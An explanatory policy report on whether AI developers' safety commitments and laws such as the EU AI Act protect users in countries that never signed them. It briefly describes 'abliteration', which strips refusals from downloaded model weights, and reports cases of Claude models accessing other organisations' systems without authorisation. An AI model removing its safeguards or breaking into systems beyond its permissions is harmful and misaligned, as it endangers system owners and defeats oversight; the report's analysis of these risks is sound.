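# Do AI companies' safety commitments apply in countries that never signed them?

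## Who signs safety commitments and where the products are used

In AI safety commitments, companies that build advanced AI models publicly promise to test them, manage the most severe risks and share safety information with governments. Companies began making these commitments in 2023, first to the White House and then at international summits. Governments signed their own declarations at some of those summits. The European Union and several US states have since passed laws that require some of the same steps.

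To ask whether the promises apply in countries that never signed them is to confuse government declarations, company commitments and laws. In a declaration, governments state what they intend to do. In a commitment, a company states what it will do, and its customers may live anywhere, including in countries whose governments signed nothing. A law binds whoever falls within its scope, sometimes including foreign companies, whether or not they signed anything.

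At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, among them. The next day, 27 states and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China, Zhipu.ai's home country, took part in the talks but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Kenya and Rwanda did sign the statement, but none of the sixteen companies has its headquarters in either country.

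Whether a country counts as a signatory depends on the agreement. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments behind the Paris Call of November 2026. India and Indonesia are not among them, though both signed the ministerial statement in Seoul. Sierra Leone signed in Paris but not in Seoul, and Brazil and Viet Nam are on neither list. The United States signed in Seoul but is not on the Paris list, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are.

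Several terms come from the Seoul commitments, available as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, so Mistral AI's is France's. A host country is one where people use a model from a developer headquartered elsewhere. In the strict sense, a non-signatory country is one whose government has signed none of the declarations below and has no frontier AI safety law of its own.

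Companies also publish safety frameworks and usage policies, which are easy to confuse. A safety framework explains how the company assesses severe risks, where it sets limits and what it will do when a model reaches one. The Seoul signatories promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in France. A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with the model.

### The main instruments

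- July 2023: the White House voluntary commitments, made by companies to the US government.
- October 2023: the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 governments wrote for companies to follow voluntarily.
- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, made by companies.
- May 2024: the Seoul Declaration, signed by ten states and the EU.
- 2024 and 2025: the EU AI Act, a law, and its Code of Practice, which model developers may sign as a way of showing that they comply.
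- 2025 to 2027: state laws on large frontier developers in California (in force since January 2026), New York and Illinois (both from January 2027).
- September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between six companies and President Trump.
- November 2026: the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed by governments and companies together.

These groups have grown since they began. Seven companies made the original promises to the White House, including one to do security testing before release (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Fifteen companies had signed by the end of 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Further organisations had also joined the Seoul list by February 2025, according to the UK government's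 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The list of governments and companies backing the Paris Call changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies on 9 November and left the text open to new endorsements. The Dutch version of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine governments, but no longer lists Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The hosts published the text as a call, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch published it as a declaration.

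Companies also sign some commitments and not others, so calling one "a signatory" means little without naming the commitment. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as creating no new regulatory requirements. Google and Meta are on neither version of the Paris list, while Microsoft is on both but did not sign the Accord.

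### Four ways a model reaches a user abroad

How well a signatory company can keep a promise in a host country depends partly on how the model gets there.

The simplest way to use a model is through the developer's own app or website, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The developer runs the service and controls all the safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are refusals the model learned in training. Others work outside the model, such as filters on questions and answers, or monitoring that can get a user banned. The developer also decides which countries to serve. For example, the country rankings in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leave out places where OpenAI does not operate.

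A programming interface, or API, lets another company's software send requests to a developer's model and receive the answers. If a firm in Jakarta builds a homework tutor this way, the developer still runs the model, so the trained refusals and any filters on the developer's side still work, and the developer can cut the firm off. But the firm writes the standing instructions that accompany each request, decides who may open an account, and is usually the only party that knows who the pupils are. The developer's usage policy binds the firm by contract, and the developer relies on the firm to hold the pupils to it. API use is sizeable in at least one large host country, India, which OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* places among the top five countries for API users.

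Control is split further when people use the model through another large firm's cloud service or product. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its Copilot assistant, and Amazon's cloud business sells access to Anthropic's. The model keeps its trained refusals, but the intermediary normally holds the customer accounts and chooses where to sell. Its contract with the developer determines who filters the traffic and monitors for abuse. The two firms may also have made different commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord, while Microsoft and Amazon did not, so a user abroad can get a signatory's model through a company that never signed.

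Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot filter that copy's inputs and outputs, see who is using it, or recall it. The only safeguard that comes with the weights is the model's training to refuse some requests. A skilled user can remove those refusals through further training or "abliteration", which finds the internal activity behind refusals and suppresses it. The developers who signed the Paris Call acknowledged this risk. According to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, they also promised mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", a phrase that is hard to apply to a copy on someone else's server in another country.

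Some companies that publish their models' weights have also signed safety commitments. Meta and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute both joined the Seoul commitments, and both praised open-source models in their statements for the UK government's press release.

The four routes affect some promises more than others. Testing a model before release can benefit users on every route, at least until somebody retrains the model. A company can directly keep a promise to monitor use, or to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous, in its own app and through its API. It needs the other firm's cooperation when the model runs in someone else's cloud, and it can do neither once the weights are on a user's own machine.

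### How much use lies outside North America and Europe

Public figures cover use through the developers' own apps fairly well but barely cover other routes. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), a World Bank paper, provides the most detailed independent estimate. It uses data from the web-analytics firm Semrush to track visits to 60 generative AI sites. ChatGPT received 77% of that traffic in April 2025, so the overall geographic pattern mostly reflects where ChatGPT is used.

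| Countries by income | ChatGPT visits, April 2024 (millions) | ChatGPT visits, April 2025 (millions) | Share of internet users on ChatGPT, April 2025 | Monthly visits per ChatGPT user, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,142 | 2,545 | 24% | 8.0 |
| Upper-middle | 490 | 1,000 | 5.8% | 7.8 |
| Lower-middle | 422 | 816 | 4.7% | 8.2 |
| Low | 2.3 | nearly 10 | 0.7% | 12.4 |

The United States accounted for about 20% of visits. Middle-income countries accounted for more than 40%, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). According to figures from Liu and colleagues, those four countries also accounted for 18% of the growth in ChatGPT traffic over the year, compared with 16% for the United States. Of the four, only Brazil and Viet Nam are missing from both the Seoul ministerial list and the Paris list.

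Income is only a rough proxy for geography, because the high-income group includes Japan and South Korea and the middle-income group includes Mexico and Ukraine. The share of use outside North America and Europe is probably above 40%, since Japan and South Korea alone contributed nearly 7% of the year's growth, but the income figures are not enough to confirm this.

The share of ChatGPT use abroad is larger when measured by users instead of visits. Almost 90% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported in The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. That figure includes Europe. The United States accounts for 20% of visits, which is more than the user figure would suggest. Americans may visit more often, or the gap may come from the method, because website data miss some use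 through mobile apps.

Whether the rest of the world is catching up with high-income countries in ChatGPT use depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues found that the high-income share of traffic rose from 55% to about 60% in the year to April 2025. OpenAI's more recent data suggest faster growth elsewhere. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that Africa and Asia have had the fastest relative growth in weekly users since July 2023. Its *From asking to doing* (2026), which puts the total number of users above one billion, reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in use per person in the second quarter of 2026. These findings can both be true, because a region that starts with few users can grow quickly and still have a small share of the total. In the World Bank data, visits from low-income countries roughly quadrupled and still made up 0.2% of all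 visits. OpenAI's releases give growth rates and rankings, but not the regional shares needed to tell whether the gap is narrowing.

Other chatbots besides ChatGPT also have users in many countries. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with Claude users from 159 countries, in 70 languages. These figures show how widely Claude has spread, but not what share of its use is in each country. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was the second most visited of the 60 tools in April 2025, and only a fifth of its traffic came from China. Its developer is not among the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul, although the governments of Kenya and India, where DeepSeek also has users, did sign there.

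These numbers exclude software that calls a model through an API, models inside other firms' products, and downloaded models that companies run themselves. Liu and colleagues say such use is growing rapidly and is often distributed differently across countries than use of the consumer sites, but they had no systematic data on it. The OpenAI releases cover only individual accounts. According to OpenAI, more than half of the active users of those accounts now write mainly in a language other than English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these languages, while Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest in share since 2023.

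## What the voluntary commitments say about where they apply

None of the five voluntary texts limits a company's promises to users in particular countries. However, the promises cover only some of a company's models, and many of the steps depend on the company's own judgement. The Seoul commitments also name the company's home government as a recipient of information that the public does not get. So on paper, a user in Lagos or São Paulo benefits from most of the promises, but the governments of Nigeria and Brazil can ask for very little under them.

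### The Seoul commitments

In the text reproduced by AGORA, the companies commit to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems responsibly". These duties apply to the company wherever it develops or deploys its models. The text contains no list of markets or reference to the citizens or residents of any country. The only country given a specific role is the one where the company has its headquarters. In the UK government's press release, Lee Jong Ho, then South Korea's science minister, described the scope broadly, saying he expected safety measures throughout "design, development, deployment and use".

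The commitments are limited by subject matter. They cover only frontier models, and the safety frameworks deal with severe risks. If a company serves a host country with an older or smaller model, it may owe that model's users nothing under the text. A signatory whose best model trails the leaders may have no covered model. The category of severe risk is also narrow. The law firm Freshfields gives two examples from the statement that ministers signed the next day: helping malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. A chatbot that gives wrong medicine doses in Hausa is dangerous, but it does not pose that kind of risk. These limits apply equally to users in the company's own country.

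Four of the eight numbered paragraphs matter most for host countries.

In Paragraph I, companies promise to assess risk throughout a model's life, including before they deploy it. The assessment "should consider" the context of deployment and how well the safeguards reduce the risks of foreseeable use and misuse. A company that opens its chatbot to Indonesia makes Indonesia part of that context, so its assessment is incomplete if it has checked its safeguards only in English. But the wording doesn't require a separate assessment for each country, and a company can consider a context only briefly.

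Companies should also consider outside test results "as appropriate", such as those from independent evaluators, their home governments and other bodies those governments think suitable. A safety institute in Nairobi could qualify if the company accepted it as an independent evaluator or if the company's home government thought it suitable. The commitments don't specify whether Kenya's own approval of the institute would count.

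Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. The company should define these thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, and align them with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined. The US government may therefore have had a say in OpenAI's thresholds, and the Chinese government in Zhipu's. Even if people in Kenya use both companies' models, their government has a say in either company's thresholds only if that company chooses to treat it as a trusted actor.

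The clause on international agreements lets a host country influence a company's risk thresholds indirectly, by making an agreement with the company's home government. According to Freshfields, the states that signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement said they aimed to develop shared risk thresholds. Kenya and the United States both signed, so any thresholds those governments agreed on would bear on OpenAI's own thresholds, and Kenya would have helped to write them. They would not bear on Zhipu's thresholds in the same way, because China did not sign.

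Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise. Companies will continue to develop and deploy a model only if they judge that the remaining risks would stay below their thresholds. In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The words "at all" are the closest the text comes to a statement about geography. A company would break this promise if it withheld a model from Europe but released it in Brazil, and a model that is never developed cannot be used in any country.

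A note at the end of the text creates a possible loophole by allowing companies to define thresholds using several factors, including "deployment contexts". A company might argue that a country is a deployment context, and so tolerate a risk in one country but not in another. The phrase more naturally refers to the kind of use, such as a public chatbot or a tool for vetted biologists. A company that set looser limits for some countries would also have to explain how it chose those limits, since paragraph II requires an explanation of every threshold. The promise not to deploy is best understood as covering every country, but each company sets the threshold at which it applies.

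Paragraph VII favours home governments over host countries in access to information. Companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, and anyone anywhere can read what they publish. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

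Under the home-government clause, if a US company finds during testing that a model can help with a biological attack and leaves the specifics out of its public report, the US government is one of the trusted actors that should normally receive more detail. The list of trusted actors is open, so the company may also include Brazil's government, but it doesn't have to. The paragraph containing this clause doesn't entitle a host country to the information, even when millions of its people use the model.

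In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company can therefore meet this promise without involving any foreign government, as long as it says so.

The companies' approaches to meeting the commitments also "may evolve", provided the companies tell the public and give reasons. A host government that relied on an earlier version of a company's safety framework would learn of a change the same way the public does.

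### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration presented its commitments as protection for Americans. Its July 2023 fact sheet refers repeatedly to Americans' rights and safety. It also lists twenty governments the administration had consulted, including those of Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. These governments could comment on the commitments but had no part in carrying them out.

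The promises themselves have no such national limit and apply wherever a model is released. In the version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* for companies that joined in September 2023, companies promise internal and external red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave before others do) for "all major public releases of new models within scope". They also promise to report publicly on what those models can and cannot do. The only hint of a national perspective is that red-teaming is meant partly to guard against "national security threats". The document doesn't specify whose security, but because it comes from the White House, it presumably means that of the United States.

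This text is more open to sharing information with other countries than the Seoul commitments are. Companies promise to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They will engage with "governments, including the U.S. government", civil society and academia, as appropriate. The U.S. government is specifically named, but it has no separate channel for details that others do not receive. However, a company can satisfy the promise by joining a forum where firms develop shared standards, and no government has a guaranteed seat there.

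Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models that are more powerful overall than the company's "current most advanced model". "Current" could refer to the day the company signed, in which case nearly every major model since 2023 would count, or to the day of each release. On the second reading, a company would have to red-team a new flagship but could then release a cheaper, weaker version that fell outside the commitments. Many people who cannot afford the flagship would probably use the cheaper version.

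The White House text uses a different standard from the Seoul text, which compares a model with the best in the industry. A company some way behind the leaders could release its best model yet and be covered by the White House text but not by the Seoul one.

Companies "intend" to keep following the 2023 commitments until there are regulations in effect on largely the same subjects. This wording does not tie the commitments to an administration, so they did not end when President Biden left office, and the text has no end date or withdrawal procedure. The text also does not specify which jurisdiction's regulations count, and it is therefore unclear whether the commitments still stand. The EU AI Act and California's law on frontier developers cover several of the same issues, but the US Congress has passed nothing comparable.

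The context suggests that the commitments lapse only when US federal law replaces them. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and promised to pursue bipartisan legislation. On this reading, the commitments still stand. But if any jurisdiction's law counts, a company could regard its promise as having lapsed once the EU or California had legislated. A user in Lagos would then lose the promise, and the new law would protect them only if it applied in Nigeria.

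The answer makes little practical difference for many companies, because the Seoul text has no expiry clause and repeats all eight White House promises in shorter form, from red-teaming to research on societal risks. It matters more for firms that signed only in 2023. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists eight that joined that September. Five of them, Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, are not on the Seoul list.

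### The Hiroshima code

The Hiroshima code of conduct has no list of signatories. The G7 governments addressed it to any organisation developing advanced AI systems, including those based outside the G7. The code therefore applies widely but only weakly commits any particular company to following it.

The code also covers the widest range of recipients of the five. Under the text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, developers should publish transparency reports for all significant new releases, clear enough for the businesses and people who use the systems. They should also work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among themselves and "with industry, governments, civil society, and academia". The code gives home governments no priority over others. But "work towards" is weak wording, and the code does not identify which government should be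 told about an incident in, say, Viet Nam.

The code's introduction accepts that jurisdictions may implement the actions in their own ways. This flexibility is for governments, and a company could not easily cite it as a reason to take less care in some countries.

Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, has run a voluntary reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. A regulator in a host country has the same access to them as one in Tokyo or Washington. The framework makes companies easier to compare, but it does not give outsiders a right to see what a company leaves out.

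### The White House Accord of 2026

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump is very short. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, quotes or paraphrases most of it. The signatories want to build a positive future for "the American people and the world", and believe that controls and audits are critical to "a safe future for everyone". These are the most explicitly global phrases in any of the company texts before the Paris Call, but they appear in passages about purpose, and the duties have no stated geographic scope.

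Those duties have four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Monitoring during deployment would naturally include deployment abroad, because a company that monitored only its American users could hardly tell whether its controls were working.

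One part of the first layer protects people who have never used the companies' products. The companies are to prevent their models from breaking into computer systems or gaining unintended access to them. According to Mascellino, this language followed a series of disclosures, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Such a system could be in any country, and its owner's government may not have signed anything.

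The accord differs sharply from the Seoul commitments on information. The audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the reported text doesn't require the company to publish them or send them to any government, including that of the United States. On paper, host countries therefore have no less claim to the reports than the US government does, but in practice the White House is much better placed to ask for them. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that Trump was considering a ten-person AI safety committee, and the companies' leaders had just met with him.

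The accord also has no counterpart to the Seoul promise not to deploy, because it sets no thresholds at which companies must hold a model back. Companies are only to fix the problems that their controls and auditors find. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as deliberately light-touch and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations, presumably American ones.

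### The Paris Call

Only the Paris Call addresses geography directly. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories state that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", and that the risks are therefore global. This is good evidence of what the companies understood when they signed. A company that signed this statement would struggle to argue that its safety commitments apply only in the nine signatory states.

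Some of the commitments would be useful to any country. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, which a ministry with no testing staff of its own could use. They also want an existing network of government testing bodies to make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". Developers also commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, but do not specify to whom.

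A less noticed clause, which could matter more, commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. The text does not specify which country's authorities are competent. If they are those of the country where a company has its headquarters, OpenAI and Anthropic would answer only to a government that did not sign. If they are those of any country where people use the model, both Sierra Leone, which signed, and Brazil, which did not, might set a standard and expect OpenAI to follow it. This is the only promise in the five texts that could be read as a commitment to obey a host country's own rules. But that is only a possible reading, and it offers nothing to a country that has no standards or authority for AI.

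The parts about harm and incidents are weaker. Policy makers "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including where harm crosses borders, but companies promise nothing on that point. All the signatories see value in sharing timely information about serious incidents between companies and government, between governments, or between companies. The only concrete next step is to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Non-signatory countries have no stated role in any of these channels, though they might hear about an incident through one.

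Even the published versions of the call differ. The Élysée and the Dutch government list "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, while the text from the Prime Minister of Canada lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared risk limits. The Seoul commitments at least require each company to set its own.

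### A company's signature and its government's

A company can make these promises whether or not its government signs anything. China did not sign the ministerial statement, but the Chinese developer Zhipu made the same promise as OpenAI not to deploy a model above its thresholds. That promise covers users in Nairobi as well as Beijing. MLex (2025) reports that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic.

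G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from the United Arab Emirates, are a less clear-cut example. They signed on 21 May 2024, and their government signed the ministerial statement the next day. But the UAE was not among the ten states behind the Seoul Declaration, and it is on neither version of the Paris list. The Technology Innovation Institute is also a government-funded research centre, so its signature is less independent of the state than Zhipu's.

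The three American companies behind the Paris Call likewise signed without the US government signing, although Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

The table shows which leading developers have signed the four instruments with lists of company signatories. A dash means the developer is not on the published list.

| Developer | Home country | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024–25 | White House Accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
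|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Meta | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Nvidia | United States | Yes | Yes (2025) | Yes | – |
| Microsoft | United States | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Amazon | United States | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| xAI | United States | – | Yes | Yes | – |
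| Cohere | Canada | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Zhipu.ai | China | – | Yes | – | – |
| MiniMax | China | – | Yes (2025) | – | – |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | – | Yes | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | – | Yes | – | – |
| DeepSeek | China | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | China | – | – | – | – |
| Moonshot AI | China | – | – | – | – |

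For a user in a host country, differences between the rows matter more than differences between the columns. Someone in Kenya who switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek moves from a developer that has signed all four instruments to one that has signed none, while Kenya's own position stays the same. Kenya's signature on the ministerial statement does not commit DeepSeek to anything, because a government cannot make promises on behalf of a foreign company.

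### Two readings of the silence

Apart from the Paris Call's sentence about borders, nothing in the texts specifies whether the promises cover use abroad. They can be read as covering every deployment, because a promise with no exceptions normally applies generally. For example, an airline that promises to inspect its aircraft before take-off is also promising to inspect them at foreign airports. The drafters could also have limited the promises by country but did not, although they included other limits. They restricted the promises to certain models, gave home governments special status and, in Paris, limited the shutdown promise to operations within the companies' control.

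Severe risks cross borders, which also suggests that the thresholds apply in every country. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon endangers Americans and Europeans even if that person is somewhere else, so a threshold that left out some countries would fail to protect the countries that asked for it.

The commitments can also be read as too vague to settle the matter. The drafters may not have considered non-signatory countries, and it is risky to infer a firm promise from an omission. None of the company commitments identifies the people it is meant to protect precisely enough for a foreign user to claim to be covered. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "should consider" allow a company to do more in some countries than in others. Some of those involved also expected national laws to supply the details. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said in the UK government's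 press release that the Seoul commitments helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

The first reading is much stronger for testing, thresholds and the decision to release. A company does these things once or a few times for each model, and the results apply wherever the model is used, so leaving a country out would take some effort. The second reading is more persuasive for safeguards that run daily, such as filters and account monitoring, because their quality can vary by language and country without anyone deciding that it should.

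Suppose a Seoul signatory tested a model properly, then monitored accounts for weapons-related misuse in North America and Europe but not in South-East Asia. If its safety case depended on that monitoring, the risk in South-East Asia could exceed the company's own threshold. On the first reading, the company would then have broken paragraph IV. On the second, it could reply that its thresholds took the deployment context into account. The Seoul text does not set up a body to decide which reading is correct.

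## How far AI safety laws reach beyond their own borders

A law that binds foreign companies does not necessarily protect people in foreign countries. The EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that do business in the Union, but its purpose is to protect people inside the Union. By contrast, the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law on frontier developers counts deaths abroad the same as deaths in California.

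Another country's law protects a user in a non-signatory country only if it binds the company whose model they use and the company's duties under it cover harm to people outside that law's territory.

### Who has to follow the EU AI Act

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model is the trained model itself. An AI system is something people can use, such as a chatbot that runs on the model. Providers of the most capable models have the duties that most resemble the Seoul commitments, such as assessing severe risks before release. A provider is the company that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name.

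Under paragraph 1(a) of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act covers providers that place a system or model on the Union market, wherever they are based. Placing a product on the market means making it available there for the first time. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines making a product available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. DeepSeek has signed none of the voluntary commitments, but it must meet the Act's duties for any general-purpose model it offers commercially in Europe.

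A developer can owe these duties even if another firm brings its model to the EU. Suppose a Brazilian developer supplies a model to a firm that builds it into an app and sells the app in Portugal. According to the news site PPC Land's summary of the Commission's guidelines, the Brazilian developer keeps the model duties unless it explicitly excluded distribution in the EU.

Point (b) covers organisations located in the Union that use an AI system under their own authority, which the Act calls deployers. The people they use it on can live anywhere. A bank in Madrid that uses AI to score loan applicants in Peru is covered, and its duties could benefit those applicants. This is probably the clearest case in which the Act helps people abroad, although it concerns banks and employers more than frontier developers.

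However, the Peruvian applicants would have to wait until 2 December 2027, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for credit scoring and similar high-risk uses until then. Point (g) also covers "affected persons" only if they are located in the Union, so an applicant in Lima would have a weaker basis for relying on the rights the Act gives such persons.

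Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use their system's output in the Union. According to *Recital 22*, this is meant to prevent companies from circumventing the Act and to protect "natural persons located in the Union". Without point (c), a company in the Union could avoid the Act by sending data to a foreign contractor, which would run a high-risk system and send back only the results. For example, an employer in Dublin could have a contractor in Nairobi screen its job applicants.

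Point (c) of the article applies where the output "is used" in the Union, but the recital refers to output that is "intended to be used" there. If a client of a Hanoi consultancy forwards an AI-written analysis to Paris without telling the consultancy, the consultancy might fall within the article but not the recital. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but cannot override its articles, so the consultancy couldn't safely rely on the recital's narrower wording. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the Act's reach more broadly still, as covering systems whose use "has an impact on people in the EU".

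The EU's output rule applies only to AI systems, not to models. A developer that offers a model only in Kenya therefore doesn't take on the EU's duties for models just because a user there emails one of the model's answers to someone in Berlin.

The Act can bind companies in a host country without protecting people there. The contractor in Nairobi has to follow the Act when it screens applicants for the job in Dublin, but it has no duties under the Act to applicants in Mombasa whom it screens for a Kenyan employer, even if it uses the same software.

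### Systems made in the EU only for export

A company in the EU can build an AI system and sell it only in other countries without having any obligations under the Act as its provider. Point (a) covers only providers that supply systems in the Union, point (b) covers organisations that use systems, and point (c) covers only companies outside the Union.

This gap extends to systems that the Act bans in the EU. From 2 December 2026, for example, the Act bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A firm in Lyon that sold such a system only to customers in Brazil would not be placing it on the Union market. The ban on use would still apply if the firm ran the system for its own purposes in France, and other French laws might apply too.

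When negotiators reached agreement on the Act in December 2023, Amnesty International said it was a double standard to let European companies profit abroad from technology that the EU considers too harmful to allow at home. In June 2023 the European Parliament had voted to cover providers in the EU that sold banned systems elsewhere, but the final Act leaves that provision out.

The usual reply is that the Act regulates the EU's internal market. EU product rules generally apply to whatever companies sell in the Union, wherever they made it, and leave the importing country to regulate exports. Brazil may want different rules, and the EU has no mandate to supervise the Brazilian market. A European exporter that had to follow both sets of rules would also be at a disadvantage against an American or Chinese rival that had to follow only Brazil's.

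The argument for leaving the matter to the importing country is fairly convincing for documentation and quality checks, where countries can reasonably make different choices, but much less convincing for banned systems. The EU already uses trade law to forbid companies to export equipment whose only practical use is execution or torture, whatever the importing country's rules. Leaving the matter to the importing country also offers little protection when the buyer is that country's government. EU export controls cover some surveillance technology, but they work through licences for particular goods and would not normally apply to a chatbot.

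The gap matters less for frontier models, because a developer that has paid to train one will usually want to sell it in Europe. Even a developer that sold its model only outside Europe might fall under the EU AI Act if it used the model internally. According to recital 97, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a developer places a model on the market once it builds the model into a system for internal use.

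The argument against applying the duties to internal use of a model is that Article 2 of the Act mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for models. Apollo Research finds this unpersuasive, because frontier developers usually build a model into some system before their staff use it. If Apollo Research is right, a French laboratory that exported its only frontier model would still have to assess it once staff used it for more than research, but this conclusion depends on a contested reading of a recital.

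### Whose risks count under the model duties

Once a frontier model is on the Union market, its provider must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 1, reproduced by AGORA, the Act's purpose is likewise to protect against the harmful effects of AI systems "in the Union".

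On a strict reading, this definition leaves out severe harm confined to another country. Suppose a model helps a political group run a large disinformation campaign in Hausa before a Nigerian election. The campaign could do great damage in Nigeria without noticeably affecting the Union market. Under this definition, the damage in Nigeria alone would not require the provider to assess that risk.

The Code of Practice gives Nigerians somewhat more. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last of these is specific to models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out that chapter's ten commitments. Signatories have to consider four risks for every such model:

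- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The Code's description of harmful manipulation does not specify where the affected population lives. A signatory therefore has to analyse this risk without first proving that a particular campaign would affect Europe, and much of what it learns about how persuasive the model is would apply in Nigeria. But the Code does not require it to test the model in Hausa. The Code also requires signatories to resolve doubts about the list of risks using the Act's definition, which is tied to the Union market.

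As with the Seoul thresholds, protection is broadest against the risks that cross borders most easily. A provider that ignored misuse in Indonesia or Nigeria would underestimate the risk to Europe, so people in those countries benefit from the risk assessment that the EU AI Act requires, even though the Act wasn't written for them.

The provider has to complete the assessment before it places the model on the market. It first identifies the risks and develops scenarios for how each might lead to harm. It then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Next it decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that might fail. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

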